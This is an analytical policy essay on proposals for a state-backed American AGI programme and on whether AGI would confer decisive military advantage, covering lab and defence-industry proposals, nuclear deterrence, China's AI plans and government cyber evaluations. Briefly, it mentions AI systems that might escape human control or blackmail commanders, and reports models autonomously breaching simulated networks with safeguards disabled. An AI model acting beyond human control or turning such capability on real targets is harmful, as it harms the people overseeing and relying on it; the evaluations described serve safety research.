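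The commission returned to AI in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, with a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from chips to models. The AI measures listed in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are protective. The commissioners wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) used in critical infrastructure or for other sensitive purposes. They also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to prove that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

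Congress had not established the AGI programme by December 2026, and the administration's Genesis Mission leaves the building of AGI to private companies.

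## What did lab insiders and defence-technology figures propose?

The commissioners never explained what their AGI programme should produce, but people in and around the industry said more about their aims. Between 2023 and 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, the heads of Anthropic and Palantir, a small consultancy, a think-tank economist and some allies of Donald Trump all described what a large state-backed AI effort would be for. They disagreed about its purpose more than their shared admiration for the Manhattan Project suggests, and most of them stood to gain from what they proposed.

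### Aschenbrenner's plan: defence first, commerce later

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. Two months later he published a 165-page series of essays in which he called the coming government effort "The Project".

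*Situational Awareness* predicted that The Project, its name for a government AGI program, would come about the way the American response to Covid did, when weeks of denial were followed by a national shutdown and spending bills worth more than a tenth of GDP. AI would keep improving until scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration would help convince them, perhaps a model that taught novices to make bioweapons or hacked critical systems by itself. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and it would have one by 2028 at the latest.

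He left the project's legal form as "a story for another day" but described some of its features. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work under constant monitoring. The companies would stay on as contractors, much as Boeing does. He noted that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by the standards of weapons of mass destruction his project would be "unprecedentedly privatized". He also suggested that the Senate should confirm its senior officials, because Congress had been told so little about the Manhattan Project.

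Aschenbrenner wrote that the AGI project "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project", whether or not it was private on paper. He granted that AGI would be dual-use but replied that nuclear technology was too, and he thought AGI belonged with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. He was blunter in the *Situational Awareness* chapter on the contest with China, where he told American labs that they had a duty to work with the armed forces and spy agencies and that "we must build AI for American defense". He argued that a lead of a year or two could prove as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War.

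He put defensive uses first, but his idea of defence was broad. It included remaking American forces within a few years, stopping Russia, North Korea and Iran from using superintelligence to develop weapons, and shutting down rogue systems produced by other people's careless projects. Disabling an AI system in another country is an attack on that country, even if the motive is self-protection. Many of the tools for The Project's early work would therefore be offensive, even though its purpose was defensive.

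Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, civilian uses of superintelligence would come later, "once the initial peril has passed". The companies would then be free to develop and sell them, as private firms did with nuclear power, while the government kept control of military uses. He expected a flourishing private market, but he gave no test for when the peril would be over and didn't say who would decide. This is a serious gap, because officials running a defence project during a long rivalry can nearly always point to some remaining danger.

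He wanted to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other NATO members, with an inner circle modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. He would offer China a share of the benefits only when it was clear that the United States would "decisively win".

Aschenbrenner's safety provisions are mostly about who is in charge. He argued that a healthy lead would allow time for safety work, but he proposed no rule for hard decisions, such as whether to delay a training run when test results are ambiguous and China may be catching up.

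He also has a financial stake in his view of AI. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, and sixteen months later Fortune (2025) described it as a $1.5 billion hedge fund. The fund benefits if other investors come to share his expectations, and trillions in public money for chips and power would presumably help too. He would less obviously profit if the government took charge of the labs, since that might cost their shareholders a great deal. His financial interest is therefore a better reason to be wary of his forecasts about the technology than of his case for The Project. He could fairly answer that he was only investing according to what he already believed.

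### How the forecast has fared

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026. He found that most of the predictions he examined about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course, but that most of the political prescriptions had not been carried out, or the opposite had happened. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the US government had loosened its export controls. In December the companies were still in charge of building the models.

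This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast yet, because it runs to the end of 2028. If the Covid comparison is right, the government will look idle until shortly before it acts, which also makes the forecast hard to test before the deadline.

Events in 2026 tested part of the mechanism he described, in which a frightening demonstration would push Washington towards a project. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his company, Anthropic, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and shown that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. The government responded hesitantly. In May Trump cancelled a draft order on AI and cybersecurity, which, Axios (2026) reported, left open how much access the government would have to the best models. In his essay, Amodei welcomed an executive order from the administration,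 but only as an incremental step towards a greater government role. The alarm led to arguments about testing and access, but nobody founded a government laboratory.

Mythos may not have been frightening enough to trigger the response Aschenbrenner forecast, but he gave no threshold, so any muted response can be read as a sign that the real shock is still to come. He also assumed that officials who took AGI seriously would want the government to control it. The present administration invokes the Manhattan Project but has not tried to take control of AGI. Either its officials do not yet share Aschenbrenner's beliefs, or those beliefs are not enough to produce a national project.

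### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei published his proposal in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's. Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about curing diseases, improving mental health and ending poverty, and only a few paragraphs cover the military strategy. Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise, and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

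Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. His "current guess" was an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary. It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. With that advantage it would pursue "robust military superiority", which he called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI for countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up competing and accepting the same bargain.

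Amodei thought that if all this worked, the result might be an "eternal 1991". When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many people in the West believed that liberal democracy had won for good, and Amodei wanted to make that victory last. He credited the strategy to a forthcoming RAND paper and warned that it would be very difficult to carry out.

He accepts much of the superiority rationale, but not its conclusion that the state must lead. Instead, he asks for close cooperation between governments and private AI companies, one of which he runs. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he would not leave civilian products until the danger had passed, because the coalition would need medicines and economic growth to offer while it was still gaining members. A poor country's access to these benefits might still depend on which side it took.

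Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to AGI, called the entente "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a country that won the race might be unable to control its own system. Amodei had set the problem of control aside in 2024 to describe what the world could look like if things went well.

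In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argued for giving democracies the tools to defeat autocracies, but "carefully and within limits". He also worried more than before about misuse by his own side. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to misuse AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and he included AI companies on the list. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He found fully autonomous weapons harder to judge because Ukraine and Taiwan might need them to survive. His main fear about these weapons was that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

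These limits mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. Amodei still wanted democracies to use powerful AI to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and he wanted democracies' intelligence services to use it to weaken autocracies from within. He did not propose a government project to build it.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, some critics pointed to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract, and others accused it of stoking fear to limit competition. The ban on chip sales to China, which Amodei thinks may be the most important measure, would also hold back some of his competitors. But his red lines would rule out some government business, so self-interest does not explain his whole position.

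By June 2026 Amodei wanted the state to take a larger role by inspecting AI models. The Decoder compared his new essay to a Cold War playbook and reported that he had moved from calling for transparency to calling for mandatory tests. Under his proposal, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed. He also wanted autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation. He allowed for stronger measures if AI systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

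### Karp and the draft order: weapons as the stated product

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and targeting software to armed forces and spy agencies. His July 2023 New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, argued for building AI weapons. He conceded that even the engineers who made the new language models did not fully understand them, but he opposed a pause, arguing that America's adversaries would not stop to debate the merits of military technology. He also criticised software engineers who were happy to build consumer products but refused to work for the Pentagon.

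He did want safeguards that would keep people in command of the machines and set technical and legal limits on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. In *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book written with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, he went further and called on the United States and its allies to start a new Manhattan Project. Its purpose would be to keep exclusive control of the most advanced AI for the battlefield, such as targeting systems and swarms of drones.

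Karp's project would not need AGI. A targeting system can be very good at its job without matching people at most other things, so he doesn't have to claim that machines will soon outthink everyone. His proposal also has the most direct commercial interest behind it, since his company already sells the kind of product he wants the government to buy. That doesn't show he is wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence of how useful such systems are in war.

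In July 2024, during the presidential campaign, Trump allies were drafting an executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). Business Insider reported that the order would also create industry-led agencies to study AI models and protect them from foreign powers. One section was titled "Make America First in AI".

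A series of projects suggests several military products, whereas Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission each had in mind one programme to reach one very general technology. The Post also noted that lighter regulation would benefit Silicon Valley investors, who were then flocking to support Trump. When Trump returned to office, his January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI leadership took up the deregulation but did not launch the military projects.

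### Gladstone AI: offensive operations from the first day

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI gave the most thought to how a national project would run. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded to write reports on AI safety and brief officials about it, and says the State Department hired it in 2022 to study the risks of AI. Gladstone's business is advising the government on these risks, and a national project would create plenty of demand for that advice.

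For *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, the Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists and visited a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Such findings led the Harrises to put security ahead of speed. They wanted the government to delay China's progress, protect the American labs, and only then pursue a superintelligence that people could control. Without good security, they argued, faster American research might help China as much as the United States. The US-China commission had recommended "racing", but its recommendation did not mention securing the results.

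The Harrises thought defence alone could not protect a project. They argued that it would need "active, offensive operations right from the beginning", including some to disrupt Chinese AI projects, and that its managers should use any useful new capability in these operations as soon as it appeared. One interviewee, a former cyber intelligence operator, thought "dual-use" was a polite way to describe superintelligence, because "it'll be a weapon for all intents and purposes". A central goal of the project would be "AI-powered denial capabilities". The Harrises redacted the details, so outside readers cannot tell what these capabilities would do or how much damage they might cause.

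The Harrises acknowledged that offensive operations could lead to escalation, possibly nuclear war, though they thought mutual sabotage was more likely. They answered that the present course is also risky, because China would probably try to sabotage a private American lab that came close to superintelligence. That may be true, but the two risks needn't be equal. A government that attacks a rival's laboratories from the first day gives that rival a much clearer reason to retaliate than a company does by being ahead. The Harrises made a reasonable case that no option is safe, but they did not show that offensive operations add little danger.

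The Harrises thought the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, with support from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the CIA. Most of the specialists they consulted, including people in government, doubted that officials could manage it well day to day, so the Harrises gave the department a supervisory role and expected the AI companies to do the building. They never quite recommended founding the project, and they presented many of their security measures as worthwhile even without it.

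The Harrises' funding plan gives civilian products a firmer place than Aschenbrenner's does. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget, so the Harrises thought public money could not cover everything. Private investors would keep funding the models and would earn returns when the project developed one that was safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on control, which investors neglect. Commercial sales would therefore help fund the project, and people with influence would have a reason to insist on them. The Harrises also wanted an economic "offramp" to bring the project's technology to ordinary Americans, but they left its design open.

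The Harrises proposed more safety provisions than any other advocate of a military lead. They argued that the project's leaders should be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if a superintelligence looked too hard to control or oversight was failing. Safety researchers should have their own budget and computing power, and be able to speak to the project's overseers without going through company executives. Several people might have to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. Until researchers had solved the control problem, the project should favour the narrowest tools that would preserve the American lead. The Harrises also hoped that better intelligence about China would give the United States the option of not building superintelligence. Some of these provisions would be hard to reconcile with a race, and the Harrises admitted that checks and balances "slow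 down progress".

### Hammond's project for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had proposed a quite different Manhattan Project in 2023, two years before the Harrises used the label. His "Manhattan Project for AI safety" would bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules, partly to calm the race among them. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks. Companies would have to cooperate on safety research and use secure facilities to train and test dangerous models. Academics would get access to large models to study how they work.

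Hammond's proposal gives the state a stronger role in some ways than Amodei's, since it would compel companies to take part. But the project would mainly produce knowledge about how AI systems fail and how to contain them, and much of it would remain useful if China had it too. Hammond saw the Manhattan Project as an example of scale, urgency and concentrated talent, while Aschenbrenner and Karp also saw it as a precedent for building a weapon.

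One part of Hammond's plan could serve other purposes. He also wanted a cloud platform on which the government could train advanced models for its own needs, which could include military and intelligence work.

### The proposals compared

The table lists each proposal's main aim and the uses its backers prioritized. No backer who prioritized military uses set out a procedure for deciding when civilian uses should follow.

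| Proposal | Main aim | Lead body | First uses named | Place of civilian uses | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Safe development of AI | Federal government, with compulsory participation by labs | Safety research, secure testing | Academic access from the start; companies keep their products | The purpose of the project |
| Karp, 2023 and 2025 | Exclusive control of the best battlefield AI | United States and its allies, working with software firms | Targeting systems, drone swarms, robots | Outside the project | Human command; limits on AI's connections to critical systems |
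| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Decisive lead over China, then stability | National security state, with companies as contractors | Countermeasures to new weapons, rebuilt US forces, enforcement of nonproliferation | After "the initial peril" | Government chain of command; a lead that leaves time for safety work |
| Trump allies' draft order, July 2024 | American lead in military AI | None named in press accounts | Military technology | Left to companies, with lighter regulation | Industry-led agencies to study and protect models |
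| Amodei, October 2024, with later essays | Lasting advantage for democracies | Coalition of democracies; private companies build | Military superiority alongside shared benefits | From the start, as an incentive to join | Red lines on surveillance and propaganda (January 2026); mandatory testing (June 2026) |
| Gladstone AI, April 2025 | Substantial lead over China, partly by delaying it | Probably the Department of Energy as supervisor; companies build | Offensive counterintelligence, "denial capabilities" | Sales of secure models help fund the project; wider "offramp" undesigned | Power to halt, funded control research, whistleblower protection |

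## Would AGI give one state a decisive military advantage?

The first step of the superiority rationale is the claim that AGI would give one state a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's case for this is strongest for hacking, since AI models can already break into hardened computer networks without help. A large lead in conventional weapons is plausible for a country that is years ahead in AI, but much less plausible for one that is only months ahead. His case is weakest on whether AGI would let a state destroy a well-hidden nuclear arsenal.

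### How AGI might win a war

Aschenbrenner's mechanism has five steps:

1. AGI automates AI research and soon produces superintelligence.
2. Billions of copies work day and night as scientists and engineers, many of them on military technology.
3. They get through a century of military progress in less than ten years. The results include superhuman hacking, drone swarms and weapons nobody has thought of yet.
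4. Robots take over factory work, so the leader can build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
5. The new sensors, drones and interceptors find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, or shoot them down on the way.

A country might get only some of these advantages. It could have superhuman hackers but no robot factories, or much better conventional forces than its rival but no way to find the rival's submarines.

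In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, described a wider range of outcomes to a Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. His five problems are "wonder weapons" that suddenly give one country a large advantage, a broader shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that themselves threaten security, and greater instability between states. Only the first closely matches Aschenbrenner's scenario, and the last three could leave the country that built AGI less safe than before.

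CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, treats new military capabilities as one of five ways AGI could change American or Chinese power. It concludes that AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead of a year or two could decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition at best matched it in numbers, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this one-sided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

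Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studied the battles of the 1991 Gulf War later that decade, put the coalition's losses at only about 240 dead. He argued that advanced weapons produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqi defenders were so unskilled. They had dug poor positions and posted too few lookouts. American marines also had very light losses, even though their tanks were older. If Biddle is right, the same technological lead would achieve less against a well-trained army.

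Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war is a poor guide to what a nuclear power would do if it were losing. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that wonder weapons would transform war but would not remove the limits on what powerful states can achieve politically by force.

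### How much a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's century of progress in under a decade implies that AI would make military research at least ten times faster. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses the same figure in an example about undersea sensing. If AI sped up that field tenfold from 2030, it would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The tenfold rate is an assumption, however. The paper found that the case for expecting faster science was getting stronger, but that there were very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward.

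If AGI made research ten times faster, a country with a two-year lead would do 20 years' worth of research before its rival's research also sped up. But if each design took 18 months to reach the troops, only designs from the first six months, or five years' worth of progress, would be in service by then. With a three-month lead, none of the new designs would be in service.

| Research ten times faster, 18 months to field a design | Two-year lead | Three-month lead |
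|---|---|---|
| Research done when the rival's acceleration begins | 20 years' worth | 2.5 years' worth |
| Progress already in service at that point | 5 years' worth | None |
| First accelerated designs enter service | 6 months before the rival's acceleration begins | 15 months after it begins |
| Eventual lead in fielded weapons | 18 years | 2 years and 3 months |

The last row assumes that the rival speeds up by the same amount and also needs 18 months to field a design. It subtracts the ordinary progress the rival makes in the meantime, so a two-year lead produces an 18-year gap rather than a 20-year one. The delay in fielding weapons postpones the leader's advantage without shrinking it, so a two-year lead could eventually produce a gap almost as large as the one Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A three-month lead could not, because research would have to run about 80 times faster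 than normal to turn three months into a 20-year gap.

Aschenbrenner could object to the assumption of constant speed. He expects AI to improve itself so quickly that a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones, and the leader's research would then keep accelerating. That would make a short lead worth more. But his claim about a lead of months then depends almost entirely on how fast the intelligence explosion would be, which nobody knows. Also, 18 months is a generous estimate for anything as complicated as a warship.

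Comparisons of public models in late 2026 suggested a lead nearer to three months than two years. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of six to ten months in its cyber tests in 2025.

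Public models may not show the true gap between American and Chinese AI. The leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers may have some too. The gap could also widen once AI does most of the research, if the country with more computing power can then run more automated researchers. In 2024, the US-China commission judged that the United States had more computing power.

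### Factories, tests and armies

Even a superintelligent AI would depend on factories to produce the weapons it designed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon describes an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Someone would still have to build the factories and set up the production lines, which would involve a thousand small decisions. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more before the swarm was of any use in a war, and the people making these decisions would have different interests and information.

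Missile defence shows how large this bottleneck can be. According to CNAS, the 2026 war with Iran took a "tremendous toll" on US munitions, including over half the stock of high-end interceptors. American companies had known how to build interceptors for decades, and better designs would not have replenished the stock.

Armed forces can also be slow to use the AI they have. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to sitting in front of a feast with your jaw wired shut. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has similarly argued that countries have gained more power from technologies such as electricity by spreading them widely through their economies than by inventing them first. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November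 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, even though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Goldman and Grossman (2026) think that armed forces are competing over the wrong thing by hurrying to deploy AI models, since powerful models are becoming available to everyone. They expect the advantage to go to whoever is best at collecting data and building models into military systems.

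Proponents can reasonably argue that factories would limit production less in the long run, because robots that can do factory work can build more factories and more robots. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year. But today's factories would have to build the first generations of robots, so production would be slowest when a short lead matters most.

The objection that armies would be slow to adopt AI is weaker than it looks, because slow adoption would hold back the rival too. It reduces the leader's advantage only if the rival puts AI to use faster, which China might. Aschenbrenner thinks China is better than the United States at building things, and notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the entire American grid has.

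Some advantages need very little hardware, and Pruet and colleagues give military planning as an example. Some moves look attractive until one thinks several steps ahead, so a commander whose AI plans further ahead than the enemy's can set traps that the enemy cannot see. A small improvement in planning might then bring a sudden jump in what one side can do. This has not happened in a real war between AI-equipped armies. The evidence is much better for hacking, which also needs no factories.

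### Hacking

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder test, which it expected to stay unbeaten for some time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the new test on its first use.

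The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier test, it had no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in these tests.

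OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though the institute cautioned that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Even so, this is the best public evidence that a lead of a few months can matter. In less than half a year, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into a hardened network to doing so every time.

The result is still a long way from winning a war. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of the test's limits:

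- No security team was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. That makes the result a poor guide to what the public can do, but a state that owned the model could turn them off as well.

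The institute also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the test required. It said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, reported weaker results, with the model solving 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

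Outside the laboratory, attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. In September, an NCSC official argued that AI favours attackers for now because they can use it more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, added that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September, though none of the weaknesses being exploited was new.

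After gaining access, a wartime cyberattack would have to disable the right systems at the right moment, against people trying to stop it, and keep them disabled long enough for other forces to benefit. A country six months ahead might manage this once, at the start of a war, and the damage could be severe. It would be unwise to count on a second success, since the defenders would be alert by then and might soon have equally good models.

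### Could AGI defeat nuclear weapons?

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of a second strike. During the Cold War, according to Lawfare, each superpower could expect the other to destroy it in return if it attacked first. Fearon argues that AGI could end this deterrence only if it let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched or defend against them almost perfectly. He thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence.

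Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear arsenal. An AGI-driven economic boom would not change that. For the same reason, he doubts that enormous growth would let one nuclear power conquer another.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could never rehearse it against the real enemy. Suppose a country has hidden 200 warheads in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the attacker has about a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more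 pessimistic about the attacker's chances. It considers tiny drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects that dozens of warheads might still be left.

The best reply is that the attempts may not be independent, because one scientific breakthrough could expose every submarine at once. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest ones, and Pruet and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Superconductors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they have to be kept very cold. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make large networks of detectors more practical. No such breakthrough has been confirmed, but if one came from research inside a data centre, the rival might not learn of it in time to respond.

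Fearon answers that the rival would have many responses, some of which it could prepare in advance. It could add decoys, move its weapons at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia's worries about American missile defences have already contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. AI can also help with hiding, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use it for deception, among other things.

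A cyberattack on nuclear command systems might avoid the need to find the weapons. Countries already keep these systems largely disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon thinks they should do so more rigorously. He also expects the effects of such an attack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in command. But he objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, since no policy could protect against every such ability.

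Fearon's argument is stronger, because an attacker would have to succeed almost completely when a few surviving warheads are enough for the defender. His case is weaker for countries with small arsenals or few submarines, and it depends on governments noticing new threats in time. He concludes that wonder weapons and a sudden shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race, and he worries more that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

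A conventional lead would still have some value against a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over the stronger one. But conventional strength affects how soon a country has to decide whether to accept more risk. In a war over Taiwan, for example, better drones, missiles and hacking might let the United States sink an invasion fleet without threatening the Chinese government's survival. China would then have to accept the defeat or risk a nuclear war to reverse it.

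## Is China in the same race, and does a state project follow if it is?

The plans Chinese officials promoted in 2026 mostly concern using AI across the economy. Some Chinese companies want to build far more advanced systems, and the government may yet back them, so the claim that a rival will build AGI if the United States does not is a forecast. Even if the forecast is right, the case for a national project is incomplete. Several authors accept that superintelligence could be decisive and conclude that this makes a race too dangerous to start.

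### What the Chinese state has asked for

The main official programme is "AI Plus", which runs through the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Planning officials said it was meant to foster new drivers of economic growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The priorities in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) include mining, aerial work and disaster response, and China has set up more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI applications. In October the industry ministry added a software plan that calls for 100 flagship AI agents and for AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews's *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

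Meeting these targets does not require AGI. Officials also put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, but this figure is hard to interpret because a factory that uses AI only to spot faulty parts might count as much as one that has automated its whole production line.

It is harder to tell how China divides its spending between AGI and industrial adoption. It had 2,185 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) of AI computing capacity at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). But that total does not show how much of the capacity trains frontier models and how much runs applications. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence on its investment supports the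 view that it is pursuing an AGI race. The paper defines racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most of one's decisions about frontier AI, and AI Plus does not meet that definition.

A government could hide an AGI programme, and some of the published goals would help one. The software plan, for example, calls for advanced programming tools, which can speed up AI research as well as ordinary software work.

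### The party, the companies and the armed forces

Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House in September that their countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Because China is behind, Xi has an obvious motive for asking the United States to compete less, so his statement is weak evidence of what he plans.

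An article written for party members is more informative. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, carried a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Still, it suggests that people close to the leadership have heard the argument that motivates American advocates of a national project. They used it to warn of danger, but a government that believed the warning might also decide that it had to reach an intelligence explosion first.

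Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Zhipu, a leading AI developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Most of the military claims concern superintelligence, so a company that expects AGI to be a very good product has no particular reason to treat it as a weapon.

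Public evidence is thinnest on China's armed forces. The 2020 contracts that the US-China commission cited show the military buying AI for particular tasks, but they do not show whether its planners have since become interested in AGI. After Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little.

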